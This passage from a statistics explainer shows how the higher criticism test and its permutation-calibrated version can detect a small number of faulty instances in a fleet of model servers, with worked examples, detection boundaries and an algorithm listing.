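Strict levels do better here because they exclude almost all the healthy replicas and keep a few of the faulty ones. But if 100 replicas were faulty, each shifted by only one standard error, the 5% level would be the best of the four. An operator doesn't know how many instances are faulty or how badly, so they can't tell which level is best. Donoho and Jin therefore tried every level up to some limit and kept the highest score.

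### The statistic from p-values

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a healthy instance would have an average at least as high as that of instance $i$. Sort these p-values from smallest to largest and write $p_{(i)}$ for the one in position $i$. The higher criticism statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 n} \ \sqrt{n}\,\frac{i/n - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1 - p_{(i)}\right)}}.$$

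The limit $\alpha_0$ is often 1/2, so that only the smaller half of the p-values counts.

This is Tukey's score with the level set at each observed p-value in turn. At the level $p_{(i)}$, exactly $i$ instances are significant, and $n p_{(i)}$ are expected by chance. The levels in between don't need checking, because the score falls as the level rises from one p-value to the next. The number of significant instances stays the same while the expected number grows.

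Suppose ten instances have the p-values 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.93. The first five give these scores:

| $i$ | $p_{(i)}$ | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.08 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 1.46 | 1.30 |

HC is the largest of these values, 5.08. Ten healthy instances would reach that value about 4% of the time, so an operator working at the 5% level would raise the alarm. No single instance would justify the alarm, because the smallest of ten healthy p-values is 0.02 or lower about 18% of the time. The evidence is that four of the ten p-values are at or below 0.05, when ten healthy instances would produce an average of 0.5 such values.

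### The same statistic as a count of instances

Stoepker and colleagues use an equivalent form that counts the instances above a threshold, partly because it is easier to adapt to shuffled data. Suppose healthy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the average $Y_i$ of $t$ scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{t}$. A number $q$ sets the threshold at $\sqrt{2q\ln n}$ standard errors, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The number of instances that reach it (the exceedance count) and the chance that a healthy instance does so are

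$$N_q = \#\left\{i : Y_i \ge \sqrt{\frac{2q \ln n}{t}}\right\}, \qquad p_q = 1 - \Phi\left(\sqrt{2q\ln n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. In a healthy fleet, $N_q$ has a binomial distribution with mean $np_q$, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$V_q = \frac{N_q - n p_q}{\sqrt{n p_q (1 - p_q)}},$$

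and HC is the maximum of $V_q$ over all $q \ge 0$. This equals the p-value form if the search there covers the p-values below 1/2. In the list of ten, a threshold at the fourth-highest average gives a count of 4 against an expected 0.5, and so the same 5.08.

The scale for $q$ looks odd, but it makes the theory tidy. In a fleet of 2,000, $q = 0$ puts the threshold at the healthy mean, and half of healthy instances exceed it. At $q = 1/4$ the threshold is 1.95 standard errors, and about 51 healthy instances exceed it. At $q = 1$ the threshold is 3.90 standard errors, and fewer than one in ten healthy fleets has an instance above it.

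### A model of sparse and weak faults

To find out how small a fault HC can detect, statisticians study fleets that grow without limit while the fault becomes rarer. The number of faulty instances is

$$s = n^{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sparse they are. When $\beta$ is 1/2, $s$ is the square root of $n$, and when $\beta$ is 1, only one instance is faulty. Each faulty instance has its average raised by

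$$\sqrt{2r\ln n}\ \text{ standard errors},$$

where $r$ measures the strength of the fault. If $r$ is below 1, a typical faulty instance lies below the level that the highest healthy ones approach in a large fleet, so it doesn't stand out.

In a fleet of 2,000, raising $\beta$ from 1/2 to 3/4 reduces the number of faulty instances from 44 to 7. The strength $r$ depends on the amount of data as well as on the fault. If the operator collects four times as many scores from each instance, the same fault shifts the average by twice as many standard errors, which makes $r$ four times as large.

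Donoho and Jin had similar problems in mind, such as detecting the use of a bioweapon from slightly raised rates of a symptom in a few places, before any single place looked alarming, or finding covert radio signals that raise the power at a few unknown frequencies. In their version of the model, each stream is anomalous with probability $n^{-\beta}$. Stoepker and colleagues instead fix the number of anomalous streams at $s$, but the limits are the same.

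### The detection boundary

If a test is any good, its chance of a false alarm plus its chance of missing a real fault should be well below 1. (An operator who ignores the data and never raises the alarm gets exactly 1.) For each $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 there is a critical strength,

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\[4pt] \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

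If $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, the best test's two error rates add up to nearly zero in a large enough fleet. If $r$ is below it, the sum approaches 1 for every test. Kotekal (2021) reports in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* that the statisticians Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin derived this boundary independently.

The best test here is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the fault. The operator must specify the fault's sparsity and strength to use it, and a wrong guess can make the test fail. Donoho and Jin proved that HC detects faults everywhere above the boundary without needing either number. Their result doesn't cover faults exactly on the boundary.

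Kotekal also gives the boundary as a limit on $\beta$ for a given $r$, which is useful when the operator knows how strong a fault would have to be to matter. For $r$ up to 1/4, faults are detectable if $\beta$ is less than $1/2 + r$. In a fleet of 2,000 with a shift of 1.5 standard errors, the boundary is about 15 faulty instances. In the limit, that is enough to detect that a fault is present, but identifying the faulty instances takes a larger shift.

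### Where the evidence is

For weak faults, the best place to look for faulty instances is at twice their average shift from healthy behaviour. A threshold this high excludes most of the faulty instances, but it excludes an even larger share of the healthy ones.

The formula for the boundary follows from comparing those two losses. About $n^{-q}$ of the healthy instances pass the threshold, so their number varies by roughly $\sqrt{n \cdot n^{-q}}$. For a faulty instance, the threshold is only $(\sqrt q - \sqrt r)\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors above its own expected average, so it passes with probability of about $n^{-(\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2}$. Ignoring factors that grow only as powers of $\ln n$, the expected score is

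$$\frac{n^{1-\beta}\, n^{-(\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2}}{\sqrt{n\cdot n^{-q}}} = n^{\,(1+q)/2\, -\, \beta\, -\, (\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2}.$$

The exponent is largest when $\sqrt q = 2\sqrt r$, or $q = 4r$, so the threshold is twice the shift. Its value there is $r - (\beta - 1/2)$. If this is positive, the score grows without limit as the fleet grows, which gives the first part of the boundary.

When $r$ is above 1/4, $4r$ is more than 1. But healthy instances almost never pass the threshold at $q = 1$, so raising it further removes hardly any more of them and still loses faulty ones. The best choice is therefore $q = 1$, where the exponent is $(1-\beta) - (1-\sqrt r)^2$. Requiring this to be positive gives the second part. The two parts meet at $\beta = 3/4$ and $r = 1/4$.

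One of Donoho and Jin's simulations illustrates the effect. It had a million streams, 1,000 of them shifted by about 2.04 standard errors. At a threshold equal to the shift, about 20,900 streams exceed the threshold by chance, with a standard deviation of 143. The anomalies add about 480, for a score of 3.4. At twice the shift, only 23 streams exceed the threshold by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the anomalies add 21, for a score of 4.3. A threshold of 3.5 standard errors gives a slightly higher score, 4.7, because the factors that the theory ignores are not negligible even with a million streams.

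### The average and the largest stream

A simpler test, based on the average of the whole fleet, works well when many instances are faulty but not when only a few are. When $s$ of the $n$ instances are each shifted by $\mu$ standard errors, the fleet average moves by $s\mu/\sqrt n$ of its own standard errors. In a fleet of 2,000 with 12 instances shifted by 2, the average moves by only 0.54, too little to notice.

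In the limit, the average and Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, are both useless against weak faults when $\beta$ is above 1/2. When $\beta$ is 1/2 or less, the average is optimal. HC also has good theoretical guarantees in that range, but Stoepker and colleagues note that it performs poorly in finite samples and suggest a different statistic.

At the other extreme, the operator can look only at the instance with the highest average. This amounts to a Bonferroni correction, which raises the alarm if the smallest p-value is at most the chosen level divided by $n$. In a very large fleet, the highest healthy average lies near $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors, and the highest faulty one near $\mu + \sqrt{2\ln s}$. The maximum test works when the faulty one is higher, so it needs a shift of more than

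$$\sqrt{2\ln n} - \sqrt{2\ln s}\ \text{ standard errors}.$$

For $\beta$ of 3/4 or more, the maximum test's threshold equals the detection boundary, so HC has no advantage in the limit. When $\beta$ is smaller, and more instances are therefore faulty, the maximum test needs a stronger fault than HC does because it does not use the excess of moderately high averages. Donoho and Jin found the same weakness in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a method for limiting the share of false discoveries, when they used it only to decide whether any anomalies exist.

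### A fleet of 2,000

For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary for HC simplifies to a shift of $\sqrt{\ln(n/s^2)}$ standard errors. In a fleet of 2,000, the boundaries are as follows:

| Faulty instances | $\beta$ | HC boundary (standard errors) | Maximum-test boundary (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| 31 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.28 |

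HC's detection boundary is only slightly lower with 12 faulty instances, but a third lower with 31, at 0.86 standard errors. If each instance supplies 400 scores, that shift is only 4.3% of the standard deviation of a single score. HC is therefore most useful when several dozen instances are faulty, which is too few to move the fleet average but enough to produce a visible surplus of high-scoring instances.

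These limits apply to very large $n$, however, so a test may still not work on 2,000 instances. Suppose 31 instances are faulty and lie exactly on the HC boundary. In theory, the best threshold is about 1.71 standard errors. By chance alone, 87 instances would exceed it, give or take 9, and the faulty ones would add fewer than five. The expected score is about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance.

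With a shift of 2 standard errors, more than twice the boundary, detection becomes plausible. About 2.7 instances, give or take 1.6, would be expected to exceed a threshold of 3 standard errors by chance, and the faulty ones add about 4.9. The average score is 3.0, close to the 3.2 or so that a stable version of HC needs for an alarm at the 5% level. That threshold alone would trigger an alarm about half the time, and searching other thresholds raises the chance somewhat. The maximum test would detect the same fault about 49% of the time and the fleet average about 40%. So HC's lead at this size is probably modest, much smaller than the gap between 0.86 and 1.28 suggests.

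Performance can approach the theoretical limit very slowly as the number of streams $n$ grows. Donoho and Jin calculated expected scores for $\beta = 1/2$, where in theory any positive $r$ is enough. The theory's rough critical value is $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$. With $r = 0.05$, the expected score is 1.64 for a million streams, where the critical value is 2.29, and 2.29 for ten billion streams, where the critical value is 2.50. With $r = 0.1$, a million streams are enough for the expected score to exceed the critical value. Donoho and Jin left open whether the theory describes small samples well. Their 2015 review is more encouraging. It cites numerical studies in which the zone between nearly impossible and fairly reliable detection is comparatively narrow for reasonably large $n$.

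### Short, unequal and erratic streams

The boundary assumes that every instance's average, faulty or not, is normally distributed with the same spread. Averages of many scores are usually close to normal, but averages of yes-or-no flags for rare events may not be. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, worked out the boundary for streams whose length is proportional to $\ln n$, where $\ln n$ is only 7.6 for a fleet of 2,000. HC is still optimal for these streams, but the boundary depends on the distribution of the scores.

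Chan's example of Poisson counts, a standard model for the number of rare events, is a good guide to flags. When faulty instances are fairly numerous, the formula is the same as for normal averages if the shift is measured in standard errors. When they are very sparse, a fault that produces extra events has to be stronger to be detected, because healthy counts reach extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts.

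Differences in traffic cause more trouble. Suppose a fault raises every score by a quarter of a standard deviation. The mean score of an instance with 400 scores will be 5 standard errors too high, but that of an instance with 20 scores only 1.1. Low-traffic instances then add almost as much noise to the count as high-traffic ones, but much less evidence. Chan proved that ordinary HC is not optimal when stream lengths vary at random. The remedy is to compute HC only for instances with at least $k$ scores, repeat this for different values of $k$, and take the maximum. A few representative values of $k$ may be enough, which saves computing time. An operator that sends the same number of probe prompts to every instance avoids the problem.

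A fault may make an instance's average more variable as well as higher, which changes the detection boundary. HC is still optimal in that case, according to results by Cai, Jeng and Jin that Kotekal cites.

### The smallest p-values

The original form of HC is flawed because the smallest p-value alone can produce a very large score, roughly $1/\sqrt{n p_{(1)}}$. In one healthy fleet in a hundred, the smallest p-value is below about $0.01/n$, which gives a score of at least about 10. The list of ten p-values had the same problem on a smaller scale. Most of the 4% of healthy lists that would reach 5.08 would do so because of a single p-value below 0.0036.

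Donoho and Jin proposed a version called HC+, which skips any p-value of $1/n$ or less. They later simulated 100,000 healthy data sets to find the value that each version must exceed for an alarm. The 2015 review gives these results for 1,000 streams:

| Level | Original HC | HC+ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.77 | 3.17 |
| 1% | 10.08 | 3.95 |
| 0.1% | 30.27 | 5.03 |

An operator that tests its fleet every hour needs a strict significance level to avoid frequent false alarms. At the 0.1% level, HC+ requires a surplus of 5 standard deviations, but the original HC requires 30, so a moderate surplus of high averages cannot trigger it.

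HC+ will probably miss a single anomalous instance if all the others are healthy, even if its p-value is one in a billion, because HC+ counts it as just one more high instance. The operator can cover this case by also running the maximum test and splitting the permitted false-alarm rate between the two tests.

Skipping many more of the small p-values would be a mistake. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, found that leaving out a wider range of strict levels severely reduces power against very sparse faults. Leaving out the loose levels reduces power only slightly when faults are moderately sparse.

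The Berk–Jones statistic is an alternative that reacts less violently to the smallest p-value. It replaces the score at each position with

$$n\left[\frac in \ln\frac{i/n}{p_{(i)}} + \left(1-\frac in\right)\ln\frac{1-i/n}{1-p_{(i)}}\right]$$

whenever $p_{(i)}$ is below $i/n$, and takes the maximum as before. This measures how improbable the count is under a binomial distribution, without treating small counts as if they followed a bell curve. In a fleet of 2,000, a smallest p-value of one in a million contributes 22 to the original HC but only 5.2 to Berk–Jones. In the list of ten p-values, Berk–Jones peaks at the same place as HC, with a value of 5.6.

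Berk–Jones has the same detection boundary as HC. Donoho and Jin argued that HC separates faulty from healthy data more strongly than Berk–Jones does in part of the detectable range, but this too is a result for large $n$. Their 2015 review cites Guenther Walther's work on a third statistic, the average likelihood ratio, which compared favourably with both in finite samples. None of the three is clearly best for a fleet of a few thousand. Stoepker and colleagues developed a shuffled version of HC and left Berk–Jones to future research.

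### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The critical values come from simulation because the formulas for large $n$ are unreliable. For the original HC with 1,000 streams, a refined formula gives 3.00 at the 5% level, far below the simulated 4.77. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, also say the usual approximation is often very poor and offer a more accurate one. Simulation is easy when the healthy distribution is known and continuous, because healthy p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the scores measure. One set of simulations therefore works for every kind of score.

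None of this helps if the p-values are wrong. Suppose an operator believes that one healthy instance in 1,000 passes a threshold, when the true figure is five in 1,000. A healthy fleet of 2,000 will then have about ten instances above the threshold where the operator expects two. The score is 5.7, and the operator raises a false alarm. Collecting more instances would make the problem worse.

A genetic example in the 2015 review suggests how large such errors can be. Donoho and Jin compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia and obtained an HC score of 6.1. Simulations that assumed normally distributed gene scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead shuffled the real data 1,000 times and recomputed HC each time, the p-value was about 0.01, 200 times as large.

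## Calibrating the test by permuting the fleet's own scores

Stoepker and colleagues calibrate HC by shuffling the real data, as in the leukaemia example. They also use the shuffled tables to estimate how many instances should pass each threshold, so the operator doesn't have to assume a bell curve for that step either.

If every instance is healthy, the scores don't depend on which instance produced them. The operator can then shuffle all the scores among the instances at random, and the new table is as likely as the real one. If a few instances are faulty, their high scores are concentrated in the same rows, and shuffling spreads them across all the rows.

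### Three streams by hand

Suppose three instances have two scores each: (1, 2), (1, 3) and (6, 7). Their averages are 1.5, 2 and 6.5. The simplest test to calibrate by shuffling is the maximum test, which uses only the highest average. Its p-value is the share of all possible orderings of the scores in which the highest average is at least as high as the real one:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{(nt)!}\ \#\left\{\pi : \max_i Y_i(X^\pi) \ge \max_i Y_i(X)\right\}.$$

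Here $X$ is the real table, $X^\pi$ is the table after the shuffle $\pi$, and $Y_i$ is the average of row $i$. Scores can move to any row and any column.

The six scores have 720 orderings. The highest row average reaches 6.5 only when 6 and 7 land in the same row, because the next-best pair, 3 and 7, averages 5. Each of the other five scores is equally likely to share a row with the 7, so the 6 does so in one fifth of the orderings, and the p-value is 1/5.

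This is weak evidence, even though the third instance looks far worse than the others. No arrangement of these six scores could give a lower p-value, so a test at the 5% level could never raise an alarm with them. But the lowest possible p-value falls quickly as streams get longer. If the three instances had five different scores each, and the five highest all belonged to one instance, the p-value would be 1/1001.

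### The shuffled version of higher criticism

HC needs more than the maximum test does. To set its thresholds, the operator needs a typical score and a typical spread, and to judge the counts it needs the chance that a healthy average passes each threshold. Stoepker and colleagues take all of these from the pile of scores. They start with its mean and variance:

$$\overline X = \frac{1}{nt}\sum_{i,j} X_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_X^2 = \frac{1}{nt}\sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij}-\overline X\right)^2.$$

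Next they count the instances whose averages are far enough above the pooled mean:

$$\hat N_q(X) = \#\left\{i : Y_i(X) - \overline X \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_X^2\, q \ln n}{t}}\right\}.$$

This is the earlier exceedance count, with the pooled mean and variance in place of known values. To replace the bell-curve probability $p_q$, they calculate how often a row of shuffled scores passes the same threshold:

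$$\hat P_q(X) = \frac{1}{(nt)!}\ \#\left\{\pi : Y_1(X^\pi) - \overline X \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_X^2\, q \ln n}{t}}\right\}.$$

The formula uses row 1, but any row would give the same answer, because a shuffle treats all rows alike. The rest is as before. The excess at each threshold, in standard deviations, is

$$\hat V_q(X) = \frac{\hat N_q(X) - n\hat P_q(X)}{\sqrt{n\hat P_q(X)\left(1-\hat P_q(X)\right)}},$$

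with 0/0 counted as 0, and HC is its maximum over a grid $Q$ of values of $q$:

$$\hat T(X) = \max_{q\in Q} \hat V_q(X).$$

Finally, the p-value is the share of orderings for which $\hat T(X^\pi)$ is at least $\hat T(X)$.

In the toy example the pooled mean is 3.33 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.36. With a grid of only two values, $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, the calculation goes as follows:

| | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ |
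|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a row's average | 3.33 | 5.80 |
| Rows above it in the real table | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a shuffled row passes | 9/15 | 1/15 |
| Rows expected to pass | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Excess in standard deviations | −0.94 | 1.85 |

HC is 1.85. Any shuffle that separates 6 from 7 puts two rows above the lower threshold and none above the higher one, so its HC is 0.24. The p-value is again 1/5.

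An operator could save some work by using the bell-curve probability instead of $\hat P_q$. The false-alarm rate would still be correct, because the last step compares the real table with shuffled tables processed the same way. However, the test would lose power when streams are short and their averages do not follow a bell curve.

### Why the false-alarm rate is right for any sample size

Suppose the fleet is healthy and all $nt$ scores are exchangeable. Then, given the set of score values, every ordering of them in the table was equally likely. The test computes HC for every ordering and ranks the results from highest to lowest. At level $\alpha$, it raises an alarm only if the observed table is among the top fraction $\alpha$ of this ranking. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the orderings can be there, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

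The argument works for any set of cards and doesn't depend on $n$, $t$ or the shape of the distribution, so it holds for three instances as well as for 3,000. Statisticians call such a test exact because its guarantee holds in finite samples, not only in the limit.

Nobody can go through every ordering of a realistic table. With 2,000 instances and 50 scores each, the number of different ways to fill the rows has more than 327,000 digits. The operator instead draws $B$ random shuffles, $X^1,\dots,X^B$, and computes

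$$p = \frac{1 + \#\left\{b : \hat T(X^b) \ge \hat T(X)\right\}}{B+1}.$$

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that this number is a valid p-value however small $B$ is, and not only an estimate of the p-value from all the orderings. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give a short argument based on exchangeability. In terms of cards, a healthy fleet's real table and its $B$ shuffles behave exactly like $B+1$ tables dealt independently from the same pile, with one then chosen at random to be called the real one. The real table is therefore equally likely to take any place in their ranking, and its chance of being in the top $k$ is at most $k/(B+1)$.

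The operator has to draw the shuffles uniformly from all the orderings. Using only some of them can make the test invalid, even if they are chosen for a sensible reason, such as scattering each instance's scores over many rows to break up clusters more thoroughly. In an example by Ramdas and colleagues, the test statistic is the sum of the first two of four numbers. The test uses the original order and two rearrangements, both of which swap the front pair with the back pair. If the front pair has the higher sum, the statistic is higher for the original order than for either rearrangement, and the p-value is 1/3. This happens half of the time by chance, but in a valid test it would happen at most a third of the time.

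Ties make the test cautious, because the formula counts a shuffle that ties with the real table as evidence against an alarm. This matters for yes-or-no flags, whose averages can take only a few values. Hemerik and Goeman also describe a version that breaks ties at random, which raises the false-alarm rate to exactly the chosen level, but two people using it can get different answers from the same data and shuffles.

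### Avoiding shuffles within shuffles

A naive implementation of the method would be extremely slow. Computing HC for one table requires $\hat P_q$, which needs many shuffles, and calibrating HC requires computing it for many shuffled tables. With 1,000 shuffles at each stage, this would take a million shuffles.

$\hat P_q$ is the same for every shuffled table because it is an average over all orderings of the pile, and shuffling doesn't change what is in the pile. In the toy example, the chance that a shuffled row gets both 6 and 7 is 1/15, whether or not they started in the same row. The pooled mean and variance also stay the same, and so do the thresholds. The operator can therefore estimate $\hat P_q$ once and use it for every table.

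Stoepker and colleagues go further and use the same set of shuffles to estimate $\hat P_q$ and to calibrate HC. In their simulations this neither hurt performance nor raised the false-alarm rate, but they offer no proof. A small change makes the guarantee exact. The operator counts the real table as a member of the set, calling it $X^0$, and estimates the exceedance chance from all $B+1$ tables:

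$$\tilde P_q = \frac{1}{n(B+1)}\sum_{b=0}^{B}\hat N_q(X^b).$$

This average is the same whichever table is the real one, so HC treats all $B+1$ tables alike and the ranking argument applies as before.

Leaving the real table out of the average gives it an unfair advantage. Suppose there is one shuffle and the level is 50%. If the expected counts come from the shuffled table alone, that table matches them exactly, and its HC is zero. The real table then has the higher HC if it has more instances than the shuffled one above at least one threshold, even if it has fewer above all the others. When each table has more instances above some threshold, the real one always has the higher HC, so the false-alarm rate can exceed 50%. If the average includes both tables, their excesses at each threshold are equal and opposite, and neither has an advantage. With 1,000 shuffles, one table hardly changes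 the average, which probably explains why the simulations found no problem.

The test is also exact with two separate sets of shuffles, as long as the set used to estimate $\hat P_q$ excludes the real table. The estimate then depends only on the pooled scores and the random shuffles, not on the real ordering of the scores.

Reusing shuffles in this way is an old technique in statistics. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* describes a method that applies each shuffle to the data for several tests at once and records all the results. These results give a p-value for each test and show how a combination of the tests behaves by chance. *Multivariate permutation test to compare survival curves for matched data* uses the same method on medical data and notes that the combined test needs no further permutations. HC resembles such a combination, with one test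 for each threshold.

### The algorithm

This listing uses one set of shuffles, including the real table:

```
input: table X with n rows and t columns, number of shuffles B, level a

m  = mean of all n*t scores
sd = standard deviation of all n*t scores
M  = (largest single score - m) / sd
K  = M*M*t/2, rounded up

for k = 0 to K:
    threshold[k] = m + sd * sqrt(2*k/t)

for b = 0 to B:
    if b = 0:  Z = X
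    else:      Z = the n*t scores in random order, dealt into n rows of t
    for k = 0 to K:
        N[b,k] = number of rows of Z with mean >= threshold[k]

for k = 0 to K:
    P[k] = (N[0,k] + ... + N[B,k]) / (n*(B+1))

for b = 0 to B:
    T[b] = largest over k of
           (N[b,k] - n*P[k]) / sqrt(n*P[k]*(1 - P[k])),  with 0/0 = 0

p = (number of b from 0 to B with T[b] >= T[0]) / (B+1)
raise the alarm if p <= a
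```

The count in the last step includes the real table, which always equals itself and so contributes the 1 in the formula's numerator. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) proves a similar guarantee if real and shuffled data follow the same rule for ties. Rounding in software can break this condition, because adding the same numbers in a different order may change the last digit. An operator who scores outputs with flags can avoid the problem by comparing whole-number totals instead of averages.

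### Choosing the thresholds

In theory, it's enough to search values of $q$ between 0 and 1 on a grid that slowly becomes finer as the fleet grows. In a real fleet the largest excess may lie above $q = 1$. Stoepker and colleagues therefore let the data set the upper end of the grid, at

$$q_{\text{top}} = \frac{M^2 t}{2\ln n}, \qquad M = \frac{\max_{i,j} X_{ij} - \overline X}{\sigma_X}.$$

At this value the threshold equals the largest single score in the table, so no average of the scores can exceed it.

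They recommend a spacing of $1/\ln n$ between values of $q$. They chose it by trying several spacings on simulations of 1,000 streams of 48 scores, 12 of them anomalous. Much finer grids did not make the test worse, but took longer to compute.

With the recommended spacing, $q = k/\ln n$, so $\ln n$ cancels in the formula for the threshold and the thresholds lie at $\sqrt{2k}$ standard errors above the pooled mean for any fleet size. The first few are at 0, 1.41, 2, 2.45, 2.83 and 3.16 standard errors. The grid has about $M^2t/2$ thresholds. With 2,000 instances, 50 scores each and bell-shaped scores, the largest of the 100,000 scores is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so there are about 480 thresholds. Nearly all of them are too high for any row to reach, and a program can skip those.

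The same data can be used to choose the thresholds and run the test because $M$ depends only on the pooled scores, so every shuffled table gets the same grid. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) has the same rule for its own permutation test, under which the analyst may choose settings from the pooled data without labels, but not settings that favour the real labelling, unless every shuffle repeats that choice. An operator who tries several grids on the real table and keeps the one with the lowest p-value therefore loses the guarantee. Searching many thresholds within one grid is fine, since every shuffled table gets the same search. *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence testing* (2026) proves exactness for another statistic that takes a maximum over a grid.

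### How many shuffles

With $B$ shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. So an operator testing at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles for an alarm to be possible, and one testing at the 0.1% level needs at least 999.

Many programs leave out the 1s and report the plain fraction of shuffles that reached the real value, which can be zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that even a p-value computed from every ordering cannot be zero, because the original order is one of them. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too low by about $1/B$. That error is harmless at the 5% level with thousands of shuffles but serious at strict levels. Suppose an operator tests every hour at the 0.1% level with only 100 shuffles. A healthy table scores higher than all 100 of its shuffles about once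 in 101 tests, which makes the plain fraction zero and triggers a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 1%, ten times the intended rate.

*More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) reports that researchers commonly use between 100 and 5,000 random shuffles at the 5% level. Using few shuffles reduces power and makes results harder to replicate. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, give an example in which the p-value from all possible orderings would be 0.06, so a test at the 5% level should not reject. With 1,000 random shuffles, the estimated p-value still falls below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time.

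This doesn't contradict the proof of exactness, which covers randomness in the data and the shuffling together. But an operator usually has one table and wants an answer that doesn't depend on the random seed. With 100,000 shuffles, the p-value in this example would have a standard error below 0.001, and a wrong answer would be practically impossible. An engineer who gets 0.06 also shouldn't try new seeds until one gives 0.05, because the guarantee covers only a single run.

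Shuffling takes little compute for a fleet of 2,000 instances with 50 scores each. Each shuffle reorders 100,000 numbers, averages 2,000 rows and compares the averages with the thresholds. This should take a laptop a few milliseconds, so 999 shuffles take seconds and 100,000 shuffles take several minutes. The program needs to store only the counts. Nested shuffling would have taken about an hour even with 999 shuffles at each stage. Generating and scoring 100,000 outputs from a language model will usually take far more compute than the test.

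### Stopping early

An operator that tests many fleets, or tests one fleet often, can save time by stopping when the answer is clear. The oldest method, by Besag and Clifford (1991), stops as soon as a fixed number $h$ of shuffles have reached the real value, or after a maximum number of shuffles. If it stops early at shuffle $\ell$, the p-value is $h/\ell$. Many shuffles of a healthy fleet reach the real value, so testing one takes only about 56 shuffles on average with $h = 10$ and a maximum of 1,000.

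The Besag–Clifford p-value is valid only when the operator follows the stopping rule. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) generalises the method so that the analyst can stop at any time. Stoepker and Castro add a further guarantee, a limit $\varepsilon$ on the chance that bad luck in the shuffling makes the p-value too low. After $m$ shuffles, of which $S_m$ have reached the real value, they find the largest $p$ that solves

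$$\binom{m}{S_m}\,p^{S_m}(1-p)^{m-S_m} = \frac{\varepsilon}{m+1}.$$

The reported p-value is the smallest such solution so far, plus $\varepsilon$. It can only fall as shuffling continues, so an operator can pause, look at the result and resume later. The suggested value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 for tests at the 5% level.

To be this certain that the p-value is below 0.05, the method with the suggested $\varepsilon$ needs 339 shuffles in a row that fall short of the real value, though 30 might seem enough. To report a p-value below 0.001, it would need about 21,700.

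Stoepker and Castro compared several methods on an experiment with 20 plants, for which they could calculate the exact p-value, 0.024. Their own method took 1,821 shuffles on average to bring the p-value below 0.05, and it did so in every run. The betting method needed only 167 but wrongly failed to reject in 1.72% of runs. An error rate that small may be acceptable for an hourly fleet test, because the next hour brings new data. Before shutting down servers, the operator would want the more stable answer.

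All these methods assume that HC stays fixed while the shuffling continues. An operator who wants to stop early should therefore first estimate $\hat P_q$ from a separate set of shuffles and not update it as new ones arrive.

### Why one score per instance is not enough

If $t = 1$, each row holds a single score, and shuffling only changes which instance has which score. The number of rows above each threshold stays the same, so HC has the same value for every shuffle, the p-value is always 1, and the test can never raise an alarm. An operator with the scores 1, 2 and 100 can't tell from shuffling whether 100 indicates a fault or is a score that healthy instances occasionally produce.

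With more scores per instance, the test can detect an instance that repeatedly scores high. It still can't detect an instance from one isolated score, however extreme. Suppose three instances have the score streams (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 100). Every shuffle pairs the 100 with a zero, so the highest average is always 50 and the p-value is 1. This is a second reason, besides averaging, why the test would not have caught the false police tip.

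The same limit affects how operators store their data. A dashboard that keeps only one daily average per server effectively reduces $t$ to 1 for that day, so the operator has to keep the individual scores, or at least several averages from separate batches of outputs.

### How faulty scores contaminate the shuffled tables

When some instances are faulty, the shuffled scores include theirs, so the shuffled tables are not quite what a healthy fleet would produce. This can't cause false alarms, since a false alarm by definition happens in a healthy fleet. But it can reduce the test's power by making high averages look more normal than they are.

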